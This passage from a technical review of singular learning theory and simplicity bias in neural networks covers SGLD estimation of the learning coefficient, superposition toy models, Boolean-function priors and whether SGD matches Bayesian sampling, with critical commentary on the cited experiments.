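For most networks nobody knows λ, but it can be estimated from how much the loss rises when the weights wander randomly near a solution w\*. Suppose a sampler visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβK), where K is the excess loss and β is a number that sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. Near the solution, the volume with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ (ignoring logarithms), so the volume with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampled losses then follow the density

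ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε),

up to a constant. This is a gamma distribution, and its mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ therefore recovers λ:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss under sampling − loss at w\*).

The sampler uses the loss on n training examples, which fluctuates randomly around the true average loss. At β = 1, the ordinary posterior, these fluctuations are too large to ignore. A smaller β lets the sampler reach higher losses, where the fluctuations matter proportionally less, but if β is too small the sampler leaves the neighbourhood of the solution. Watanabe proved that β = 1/log n is a suitable compromise. The average of n times the loss then matches the free energy, nL + λ log n, to leading order, so subtracting nL and dividing by log n gives the same estimator. With a million examples, β is about 0.072, and for a solution with λ = 50 the loss rises by about 0.0007 on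 average.

Lau and colleagues adapted this method to large networks. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which is gradient descent on small batches of data with added random noise. The sampler starts at w\* and repeats the step

change in w = −(η/2) × [nβ × gradient of the batch loss + κ(w − w\*)] + noise,

where η is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each weight. The gradient pushes the weights towards lower loss and the noise spreads them out. The term with κ pulls them back towards w\*, so that the sampler measures one solution instead of drifting to another. At each step the program records the batch loss. It discards the early steps, averages the rest, subtracts the loss at w\* and multiplies by nβ.

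The pull also changes what the estimator counts. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures h₁, h₂, …, a short calculation gives

2λ̂ = nβh₁/(nβh₁ + κ) + nβh₂/(nβh₂ + κ) + …

This is MacKay's count, with κ in place of the prior precision and the curvatures scaled down by β. With a million examples and κ = 1, a direction with curvature below about 0.000014 adds less than half a parameter. The estimator therefore counts parameters at a finite tolerance, as in the two-weight example, although it is meant to estimate the limit. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that it has the right limit for suitable values of κ.

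Their advice on settings comes mainly from experience with linear networks. The step size matters most. If it is too small, the loss cannot rise to its long-run level in time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. As a check, they calculate how often an exact sampler would have accepted the same steps, and aim for an acceptance rate of 90% to 95%. The run should continue until the recorded loss has stopped rising, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. They suggest a κ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong. A larger value can overwhelm the loss gradient, while a smaller one can let the sampler reach a region with lower loss than w\*, which produces a negative estimate.

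### Calibration on linear networks

Before Aoyagi's 2024 formula, researchers could check such estimates against exact values only in small models. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) did so with two-layer linear networks. In a similar check, *Learning under Singularity* (2024) estimated λ as 6.33 for a 3-3-4 network with a rank-3 target, where the exact value is 6.

Lau and colleagues generated 545 random linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to about 100 million, with up to 40 hidden layers and widths of up to 3,000. Each weight matrix had a 50% chance of being reduced to a random rank. They fed 100,000 or a million random inputs through each network to create the data, then ran SGLD for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept only the last tenth. The estimates followed the exact values closely across the whole range. They also did so when the sampler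 started from a solution found by ordinary SGD.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because the formula gives the smallest of the local learning coefficients, while the estimator measures the one at a single solution. The two can differ noticeably in linear networks, although Lau and colleagues, while not certain, do not expect them to differ much. For a rank-2 target in the 10-10-10 network, there is a solution in which A has rank 2 and B is invertible. Changing A alone can then produce any small change in the product, so the loss curves upwards in 100 directions and the local count is 100, compared with 84 for the whole space. A perfect estimator would therefore appear to be 19% too high at this solution. A difference of that size is hard to see on the main plot, whose logarithmic axes cover several orders of magnitude.

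Some of the test solutions were still truly degenerate. If B has rank 3 in the same example, the Hessian has rank 44 but the local count is 84, so an estimator has to account for more than second derivatives to get the count right.

In the largest runs, the pull towards the solution had almost no effect. With the reported step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸, it would cancel only about 0.05% of a displacement in 50,000 steps. The noise moves a weight in a flat direction by only about 0.03 in that time, so the sampler stays near the solution because the run is short. What the estimator measures therefore depends partly on the length of the run, and comparisons between networks need the same settings.

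*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes the same calibration and adds two checks on small ReLU networks. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and corrects its numerical errors. This supports the use of small batches, but both samplers rely on the same formula, so their agreement does not show that the estimate equals λ. Furman and Lau also rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, in a way that leaves the function and the true λ unchanged. The estimate also stayed constant, but only because they adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling.

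Furman and Lau then used the estimator to track λ while training linear networks with five inputs and five outputs, from very small random weights, on a target of rank 5. At each checkpoint they estimated λ using a loss that compares outputs with the checkpoint's own, as in the behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues, so that every checkpoint was a minimum. The training loss fell in steps as the network learned maps of increasing rank, and the estimated λ rose at each step. Gradient descent therefore passed through simple, degenerate maps before reaching complicated ones. But Furman and Lau chose small initial weights because such weights were known to produce this sequence, and the final map had full rank because the target required it. The experiment does not show that SGD is more likely to reach a degenerate solution than a less degenerate one with the same loss.

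### Beyond linear networks

A more recent test gave much worse results. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, developed an algorithm that calculates λ exactly for any polynomial loss with two parameters. They applied it to networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer, with powers as activation functions and a target of zero. SGLD underestimated λ in all twelve cases where both methods gave an answer. With squared activations, the error grew steadily with depth:

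| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used fixed settings and acknowledge that the method is sensitive to them. Their step size and run length may explain the error in the estimate. In 10,000 steps the noise moves each parameter by only about 0.3, and the five-layer network's loss is almost perfectly flat over that distance, so the sampler hardly ever reaches the region where the loss rises. Longer runs or larger steps might correct the estimate. Without the exact value for comparison, though, a flat record of the loss could easily be mistaken for evidence that the sampler had settled.

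These networks are tiny and unusually degenerate, so we can infer little about ordinary networks from the size of the errors. But their higher-order flatness can push 2λ far below the number of pinned weights, a kind of degeneracy that linear networks lack. The linear tests also used noiseless data generated by a network of the same architecture. Real data add random fluctuations to the estimate, on a scale of √(λ/(2 log n)) according to Lau and colleagues' expansion, or about 1.3 for λ = 50 and a million examples.

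Furman and Lau accept that the estimator's success on linear networks does not establish its accuracy on nonlinear ones, and say that testing it there will take new mathematics to supply exact values. Until then, the estimates for ResNet18 and language models cannot be checked against exact values, and Lau and colleagues recommend using them mainly to compare similar networks measured with the same settings.

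## A toy model of superposition: trading fit against degeneracy

A degenerate solution can have a higher loss than other solutions, but in the free energy formula its low λ can offset its poor fit. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough for the loss and λ to be known exactly at several competing solutions. They predicted how many data points the Bayesian posterior would need to move from one solution to another, checked the prediction by sampling, and then trained the same network with SGD.

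### Six features in two dimensions

The network receives six numbers, called features, and has to reproduce them after squeezing them through two hidden units. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced this kind of model in 2022 to study superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. The network computes

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a list of six biases, so there are 18 weights in total. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. In Chen and colleagues' version, only one feature is active at a time. Each data point has one randomly chosen feature with a value μ between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The loss is the average squared distance between input and output.

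When feature j is active, output i is ReLU(μ W_i·W_j + b_i). This should equal μ if i = j and zero otherwise. If two arrows are at least 90° apart, their dot product is zero or negative, and neither feature affects the other's output. Four arrows of length 1 at right angles therefore reproduce four features perfectly. With five or more, neighbouring arrows are closer than 90°, and each feature leaks into its neighbours' outputs. Negative biases block most of the leak but also distort the correct output.

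Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons of arrows are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. In the pentagon, five arrows each have length 1.17 and a bias of −0.28, and the sixth output is always zero. An active feature leaks into a neighbour's output only when μ is above 0.67. In the hexagon, all six arrows have length 1.32 and a bias of −0.62.

Leaving out one feature adds 1/18, or 0.0556, to the loss, because each feature is active a sixth of the time and the average of μ² is a third. Most of the pentagon's loss of 0.0687 comes from the missing feature, and errors on the other five add only 0.0132. The hexagon represents all six features, each less accurately than the pentagon represents its five, but its total loss is lower, at 0.0482. The 5+ variant of the pentagon has a zero arrow for the sixth feature and a bias of 1/12, which is that feature's average value.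 Predicting this constant lowers the pentagon's loss by (1/12)², or 0.0069.

Regular arrangements also appear in larger versions of the model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that if features use the full capacity of the hidden layer, they form groups called tight frames. In a tight frame, the squared components of the arrows along any direction add up to the same total, as they do in a regular polygon.

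### Counting the directions that change the loss

Near the pentagon, 5+ and the hexagon, the loss curves quadratically in some directions and is flat in the rest, so λ is half the number of curved directions. Rotating all the arrows together leaves every dot product unchanged, so one of the 18 directions is flat at every solution. At the hexagon the other 17 directions are curved, so λ = 8.5.

The pentagon has three more flat directions than the hexagon. Its sixth arrow can move in two dimensions if it stays short, and its sixth bias can change if it stays negative enough, because the sixth output remains zero. That leaves 14 curved directions, so λ = 7. The hexagon fixes both coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias, which adds 3/2 to λ. The 5+ solution fixes the same three parameters, since the arrow must be zero and the bias exactly 1/12.

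| Solution | Curved directions (2λ) | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 14 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5+ | 17 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 17 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

If simplicity means representing fewer features, the pentagon is both simpler and more degenerate than the hexagon. The 5+ solution has the same effective parameter count as the hexagon but represents one fewer feature, so the rankings by simplicity and degeneracy do not match exactly. For the square solutions, the second derivatives depend on the direction of approach, and Chen and colleagues had to estimate λ by sampling.

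### When the posterior should switch

The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.02055 and its λ is higher by 1.5. To leading order, the two solutions have equal free energy when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n,

which gives n ≈ 445. With 200 data points, the hexagon's better fit lowers its free energy by 4.1, but its higher λ raises it by 7.9, so the posterior favours the pentagon. With 1,000 data points the figures are 20.6 and 10.4, and it favours the hexagon. On these terms 5+ always loses to the hexagon, which has the same λ and a lower loss.

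Chen and colleagues also include a constant for the prior, a Gaussian with variance 1 on each weight, which makes large weights less probable. The constant is half the squared length of the weight vector. It is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, which has longer arrows and one more of them. The difference of 2.75 moves the predicted switch to 601 data points.

To test this, they drew samples from the posterior for ten random datasets at each value of n. They classified each sampled network by the number of corners in the outline of its arrows and the number of positive biases, and inspected samples to check that these were close to the known solutions. The most common solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 data points. Below about 400, the samples were too scattered to classify reliably. Sampling a version with five features also showed a switch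 from the square to the pentagon.

The experiment directly supports the claim that a simpler solution can dominate the posterior when data are few, even though it fits worse. It gives weaker support for the exact number of data points at which the posterior switches to the better-fitting solution. The model's probability for a data point is proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so the loss in the free energy formula should be half the squared error. Chen and colleagues based their prediction on the losses in the table, which lack this factor of ½. Including it moves the predicted switch to about 1,010 data points using only the leading terms, or about 1,320 with the prior constant added.

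Other neglected constants bring the prediction back down. The pentagon's sixth arrow must be short enough not to trigger the other outputs, and its bias must stay below a limit that depends on the arrow. Only about 1.4% of random draws from the prior satisfy both conditions. This can add as much as 4.3 to the pentagon's free energy, which could lower the predicted switch from 1,320 to about 830. The estimate also leaves out the curvatures of the two solutions, which can matter as much. The close match between 601 and the sampled range may therefore be partly luck.

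The solution that dominates the posterior can be the worse predictor. A Bayesian learner restricted to the weights near one solution would have an expected loss on new data of about L + λ/n, by the same reasoning that gave λ/n in the background section. With 500 data points and the factor of ½ included, this loss is 0.048 for the pentagon and 0.041 for the hexagon, although the pentagon still dominates the sampled posterior. If the formula holds for so few data points, the hexagon predicts better from about 146 points onwards. The posterior switches to the hexagon later because free energy is the sum of the prediction losses from the first data point on, and the hexagon's early losses are higher.

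### More training is not more data

In a Bayesian transition, probability shifts from one region of weight space to another as the dataset grows. The two regions can be far apart because no single network has to move between them. During training, the dataset usually stays fixed, and the weights need a path from one solution to the next. Chen and colleagues call this kind of change a dynamical transition.

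They trained the network with SGD on 1,000 data points for 4,500 passes, starting close to square solutions so that transitions would be easier to see. Fewer than ten of the 30 runs moved from one known solution to another. In those runs the loss stayed on a plateau, fell suddenly and settled on a lower plateau, while the estimated λ rose. One run went through two versions of the square and ended at the pentagon, with the last transition lowering the loss from 0.104 to 0.069. In separate, more carefully tuned estimates, λ was about 5.8 for the square and 7.7 for the pentagon; the exact λ for the pentagon is 7. Another 400 runs, which started from posterior samples, also spent long periods on plateaus at the known solutions.

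Chen and colleagues propose that dynamical transitions have Bayesian antecedents, meaning that for each transition between two solutions in training, there is some number of data points at which the same two solutions swap order in posterior probability. For the step from the square to the pentagon, their formula puts this swap at about 380 data points. They found likely antecedents for most of the observed transitions, but two cases were inconclusive because the swaps would occur with too little data for the formula to be reliable.

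A Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in training. None of the runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon dominates the posterior at 1,000 data points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be too far apart or separated by high loss, or that the transition may be rare. Another plausible obstacle is that, at the pentagon, the sixth output is zero on every input, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it.

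SGD sometimes went from the pentagon to 5+. With the table's losses and the prior constants, 5+ would become more probable than the pentagon under the posterior at about 1,600 data points, when the hexagon is already far more probable than either. So this transition has an antecedent only in the weak sense that the order of two improbable solutions reverses.

Lower-loss polygons generally have a higher λ in this model, so almost any method that reduces the loss would make λ rise during training. As in the experiment on linear networks, the rise is therefore not evidence that SGD prefers degenerate solutions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) points out that even in Bayesian transitions, λ can fall when two solutions have the same loss, if the one with the lower λ has larger lower-order terms in its free energy.

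*You Are What You Eat* (2025) states the assumption needed to connect the two processes, which is that SGD after t steps favours the same solutions as the posterior at some n that increases with t. The missing step from the pentagon to the hexagon shows that this cannot hold in general, at least for runs of ordinary length. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) argues that loss and λ also play leading roles in training transformers, the kind of network used in language models, but attributes this to an "as-yet-unknown" principle.

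A theory of training would also have to explain how long each transition takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) applies a law of chemical reaction rates to this question. (Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data.) The paper tests whether differences in free energy predict transition rates in 60 trained toy models of superposition. In chemistry, however, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which is not determined by the difference in free energy between them.

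### What carries over to larger networks

Chen and colleagues could compare theory with sampling because they knew the important solutions in advance and could recognise them by shape. Sampling became unreliable even in this network when there was much more data. At 4,000 data points, most sampling runs started near 5+ and rarely left, and only one of them moved from there to the hexagon. In a large network, researchers generally do not know the competing solutions, so they have no comparable way to check a predicted switch.

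The data are also unusually simple, with one active feature at a time, equally common features and no noise. Under these conditions, a better fit to a large dataset means representing a real feature that the simpler solution leaves out. In other tasks, the extra complexity can be less useful. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studies transformers that learn from examples in their input, using a Bayesian model with a similar trade-off between loss and complexity, though not one based on λ. When the training tasks are not very diverse, longer training shifts the balance from a simpler solution that generalises to one that memorises the training tasks.

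## Small networks on Boolean functions: measuring how many weights give each function

A Boolean function takes inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. There are finitely many such functions for a fixed number of inputs, so researchers can estimate the function prior P(f) by drawing a network's weights at random and counting how often each function appears. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this for a network with seven inputs in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

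### Drawing weights and counting functions

Seven binary inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and about 2,000 weights, and Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that it can compute almost all of these functions. They drew its weights from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, ten billion times in the largest sample and ten million times in each of the others. The choice of distribution hardly affected the results.

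If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function with rank r was close to

P = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r).

This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. Extending it to the least common of the 2¹²⁸ functions gives a range for P(f) of 39 orders of magnitude, which is the estimate Valle Pérez and colleagues report. Their sample of ten billion draws covers only about eight of these orders, because it cannot measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰. If the formula is right, about a hundred million functions can be expected to appear at least once in such a sample, and together they have only a fifth of the total probability.

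Degeneracy is extreme in this experiment because the network's output is rounded to 0 or 1. A small change to any weight usually leaves all 128 outputs the same, so each function fills a solid region of weight space. If the loss is the share of wrong outputs, the low-loss volume V(ε) stops shrinking once ε is below 1/128, so the exponent λ is zero for every function. Functions differ only in the size of their regions, which P(f) measures. The experiment can therefore show whether simpler functions have more volume, but not whether they have a lower λ.

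### Measuring simplicity by compression

To rank functions by simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each one as a string of 128 bits, listing its outputs for the inputs 0000000 to 1111111 in numerical order. They then measured how well the string compresses. The Lempel-Ziv method splits a string into words from left to right. Each word is the longest stretch that already occurs earlier in the string, plus one new bit. The complexity of a string of 128 bits is

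K = 7 × (average number of words, reading forwards and backwards),

where 7 is the base-2 logarithm of 128. The two constant strings are an exception, with K set to 7.

For example, the function that returns its first input has a string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. This string splits into three words: a single 0, then 63 zeros and a one, then the remaining 63 ones. The reversed string also splits into three words, so K = 21. Strings without repeated patterns split into many more words.

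All the functions with high probability had low complexity. Trained networks also made more errors on inputs left out of training when the target function was more complex. On truly random targets they did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. A function that is nearly always 0 is both simple and easy to predict, so Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and found that errors still rose with complexity.

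### The bound from algorithmic information theory

Valle Pérez and colleagues connect these counts to a general bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived in 2018, which comes from an argument about codes. Someone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could, with enough computing time, work out P(f) for every function. They could then assign short codewords to common functions and long ones to rare functions, using about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. A description of the architecture and the codeword together identify the function. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, therefore satisfies

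K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + b,

where b is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the architecture and the weight distribution. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+b). Nobody can compute K(f) in general, so in practice a measure such as Lempel-Ziv complexity replaces it, with a constant a to adjust the scale:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

A function with high probability must therefore have a short description. A simple function can still have low probability, because its codeword may be much longer than its shortest description. A uniform prior, with P(f) = 2⁻¹²⁸ for every function, also satisfies the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the bound does not prove that a bias exists, and use it only to predict what form any bias would take.

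The bound is informative only if there are many functions and far more weight settings than functions. The parameter-function map must also be nonlinear, and it must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but compression algorithms cannot shorten. Finally, the map must be much simpler than a typical function. This excludes the earlier example y = (1 − u²)g(x), where g is a table of a million random digits, because a description of that network has to include the table.

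The seven-input network probably does not meet the condition either. A typical function of seven inputs takes 128 bits to write down, or 16 characters of text, and a program that builds a network is normally longer than that. The argument works better with more inputs, because the length of a typical function doubles with each extra input while the description of the network barely grows. With seven inputs, the evidence for a bias comes from the counts rather than the bound.

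Mingard, Rees and colleagues also describe a theorem for the simplest architecture, a network with no hidden layer and no bias term. Under weak assumptions about how the weights are drawn, such a network is equally likely to produce any possible number of ones among its outputs. With seven inputs, the function that always returns 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, compared with 1/2¹²⁸ if all Boolean functions were equally likely.

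### Weakening the bias

These experiments do not show whether the bias causes good generalisation or merely accompanies it. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether test error changes too. This is hard in ReLU networks, where the scale of the random weights barely affects the bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) therefore uses tanh networks with seven inputs, ten layers and 40 units per layer.

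The initial weights are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ_w divided by the square root of the layer's width. If σ_w is below 1 and there are no bias terms, the network is in the ordered regime, where two different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. Above 1, it is in the chaotic regime, where changing a single input bit can lead to an unrelated output. The experiments compare values of σ_w from 1, at the border between the two regimes, to 8, deep in the chaotic regime.

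In samples of 100 million draws, the bias towards simple functions weakened as σ_w increased. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still an estimated 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

The next experiment trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs, using 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made far more test errors. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. The networks with σ_w = 1 usually found a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually found a more complex one. In another experiment, with 100 training inputs and 10,000 trained networks, σ_w = 1 gave no solutions with a complexity much above 70, and σ_w = 8 gave none much below it.

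Changing σ_w also changes where gradient descent starts and how it moves, so the difference in test error could have come from training rather than from the prior. To check this, the paper predicts the complexity of the learned functions without using gradient descent. Let P(K) be the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K, and let ε(K) be the error rate of the best few functions at that complexity. After m training examples, the predicted probability of learning a function of complexity K is proportional to

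P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m.

The second factor is the chance that a function with error rate ε(K) fits all m examples. This rough calculation reproduced the main trends for both values of σ_w, several targets and several training set sizes, which supports the view that the prior is the main cause. However, the networks were trained with a version of SGD that returns more often to the examples the network gets wrong. Valle Pérez and colleagues had introduced this version because ordinary SGD often failed to fit Boolean targets.

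### Why the bias has to be exponential

A preference of 10²⁵ to one for the simplest functions is not enough because complex functions are so much more numerous. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

When α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. The measured P(K) at σ_w = 1 was nearly flat. The ranking formula for the ReLU network implies the same result, because the functions ranked between 2^k and 2^(k+1) together have about 1/128 of the probability for every k.

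With α = 0.9, a given function of complexity 28 is 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times as probable as a given function of complexity 128. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 128, so a random draw is about a thousand times more likely to produce a function of complexity 128 than one of complexity 28.

Training data can offset some of this imbalance. A function unrelated to the target fits 64 training examples with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Assuming complexities range from 0 to 128, the last column of the table compares the weight of a target of complexity 20 with the combined weight of all functions that fit by chance.

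| α | Odds of drawing complexity 128 rather than 28 | Odds of the target against accidental fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 10¹¹ to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 to 1 | 7 × 10⁸ to 1 |
| 0.5 | 10¹⁵ to 1 | 1 to 3,500 |

The 2025 paper warns that a learner with α even slightly below 1 is likely to overfit. By this calculation, 64 examples are plenty for a simple target when α = 0.9, so the risk depends on the amount of data and the target. But the calculation is optimistic because it leaves out functions that agree with the target on most inputs and so fit the examples easily.

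For the network with σ_w = 8, the same idealised formula reproduces the preference of 10²⁵ to one when α is about 0.67. With this α and 64 examples, accidental fits outweigh any target with a complexity above about 28 out of 128, so the network could reliably learn only very simple targets.

### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether training favours the same functions as random sampling. They compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the chance that training from random initial weights ends at f. P_B(f|S) is the posterior probability of f, which is also the chance that guess-and-check returns it.

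All the candidate functions agree on the training examples, so Mingard and colleagues identified each one by the labels it gives to a test set. To estimate P_SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each one when it first labelled every training example correctly, and counted how often each set of test labels occurred.

Guess-and-check would take far too long on these tasks, so Mingard and colleagues approximated P_B. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, a network with random weights is a Gaussian process, meaning its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture and weight scale determine this distribution. For networks trained on squared error, they sampled outputs from the Gaussian posterior and rounded them to labels. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the posterior has no simple formula, so they used a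 further approximation called expectation propagation.

The two probabilities were strongly correlated for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The correlation also held for four common variants of SGD. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data, and training mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest P_B. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map, not SGD, is the main reason these networks generalise. Batch size, learning rate and optimiser had smaller effects.

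The comparisons would miss any function that the posterior favours but training never reaches, because with squared error they cover only functions that both methods found, and with cross-entropy they start from functions that training found. All the tasks had two classes, and the networks had wide layers to keep them close to the infinite-width limit. Mingard and colleagues mention that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when they sampled the posterior of finite-width networks.

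The result can also depend on the assumed prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues had made a similar comparison on Boolean functions, training on 118 of the 128 inputs so that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions fitted each training set. The probabilities agreed well when the Gaussian process used a standard deviation of 10 for the weights and biases, before scaling by layer width, but much less well when it used 1. In their larger networks, the variance of the weights after training was about a tenth of what they had assumed. They suggest that SGD may therefore add a useful bias of its own, perhaps by favouring flat regions more strongly than their volume alone would predict.

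### Other measures of simplicity

Lempel-Ziv complexity could be misleading if the network is biased towards some other kind of simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore compared P(f) with several other complexity measures and found a similar bias with all of them. These included the length of a logical formula for the function, the critical sample ratio (the share of inputs for which flipping some single bit changes the output) and average sensitivity (the share of all single-bit flips that change the output).

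The measures can still give conflicting results for individual functions, as a calculation for four functions of seven inputs shows. Parity returns 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1.

| Function | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Critical sample ratio | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| First input | 21 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Second input | 28 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Parity | 91 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows differ only in the order of the inputs. The weights for each input come from the same distribution, so the two functions have exactly the same P(f), but their Lempel-Ziv complexities differ. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider such effects negligible when the inputs are in a simple order.

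Parity is a more serious problem for the idea that networks prefer short programs. A one-line program can compute parity for any number of inputs, but Mingard, Rees and colleagues report that trained networks can do worse than chance on it. Average sensitivity reflects this difficulty, since flipping any input bit changes the output, but the critical sample ratio is the same for parity and for a function that copies one input.

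The research organisation EleutherAI looked for the bias using volume instead of compression, and did not find the expected pattern. The paper *Neural Redshift* had reported that random networks tend to compute simple functions, and that larger weights and more layers make the functions more complex. EleutherAI estimated the volume of weights around a random network that give nearly the same outputs. If more complex functions occupy less volume, larger weights and extra layers should reduce this volume, but they did not in tests with five activation functions, one to five additional layers and a tenfold range of weight scales.

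The volumes also did not predict how networks learned. Networks with ReLU units had similar volumes to networks with GELU units, a smoother alternative, but more of the GELU networks generalised on an addition task. EleutherAI concludes that a single measure of complexity is unlikely to capture a network's bias.

This result is compatible with the Boolean counts because the two concern different volumes. P(f) includes every region of weight space that computes f, while EleutherAI's estimate includes only the part of one region that can be reached in a straight line from a given network without changing the outputs too much. A function could have a high P(f) because it has many small regions. However, the result is evidence against using the volume around one solution as a general measure of simplicity.

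### From seven bits to real tasks

The Boolean experiments measure a function's complexity from a complete list of its outputs. This is impossible for images, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images of 784 pixels even if each pixel is only black or white. Researchers instead look at how a network labels a limited sample of images, and measure complexity with a version of the critical sample ratio that counts the images whose label would change if the image were altered slightly.

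Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the weights of a four-layer convolutional network 250 times and recorded its labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The labellings with a lower critical sample ratio had higher estimated probabilities. The 2025 paper reports that larger initial weights made random tanh networks produce more complex labellings of handwritten digits, and that larger weights and more layers raised the test error of trained networks on digits and CIFAR-10. These results fit the Boolean ones but are based on a different measure of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has compared the measures on these image sets.

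Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ Boolean targets, every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so a bias that improves results on simple targets must worsen them on others. Some evidence suggests that natural images have a simple structure. Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite estimates that digit images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, vary in about 35. Even so, the labels could depend on the images in a complicated way.

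A more direct test is to ask how well the prior predicts real labels. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all m labels in a training set. For a learner that samples from the posterior, a theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − expected error) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1).

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this to sets of 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. They estimated P(S) with a Gaussian process and assumed that SGD samples roughly evenly from the weights that fit. For convolutional networks, the results were:

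| Images | Test error after training | Bound from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Clothing | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The bounds are well above the actual errors but put the three tasks in the right order. They imply that the prior gives the correct labels an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.87 per digit image and 0.52 per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The measured bias therefore fits the digit labels much better than the CIFAR-10 labels. The order of the bounds depends partly on the assumed scale of the weights. For a fully connected network, one choice of scale made the bound for digits higher than the bound for clothing.

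## Image classifiers: random sampling against gradient training

There are two competing explanations for why trained image classifiers work on images they have never seen. Under the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training images also classify new images well, so nearly any method of finding a fit will find a good one. The other explanation is that typical fitting solutions generalise poorly, but gradient descent, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, reaches unusually good ones. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because the loss does not explicitly include it.

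We can compare the explanations by measuring the test accuracy of a typical weight setting among those that fit the training images, and the test accuracy of a network trained on the same images by gradient descent. If the two are equal, gradient descent contributes nothing beyond finding a fit. Mingard and colleagues approximated the first accuracy with infinitely wide networks. The experiments below sample finite networks, which is much harder.

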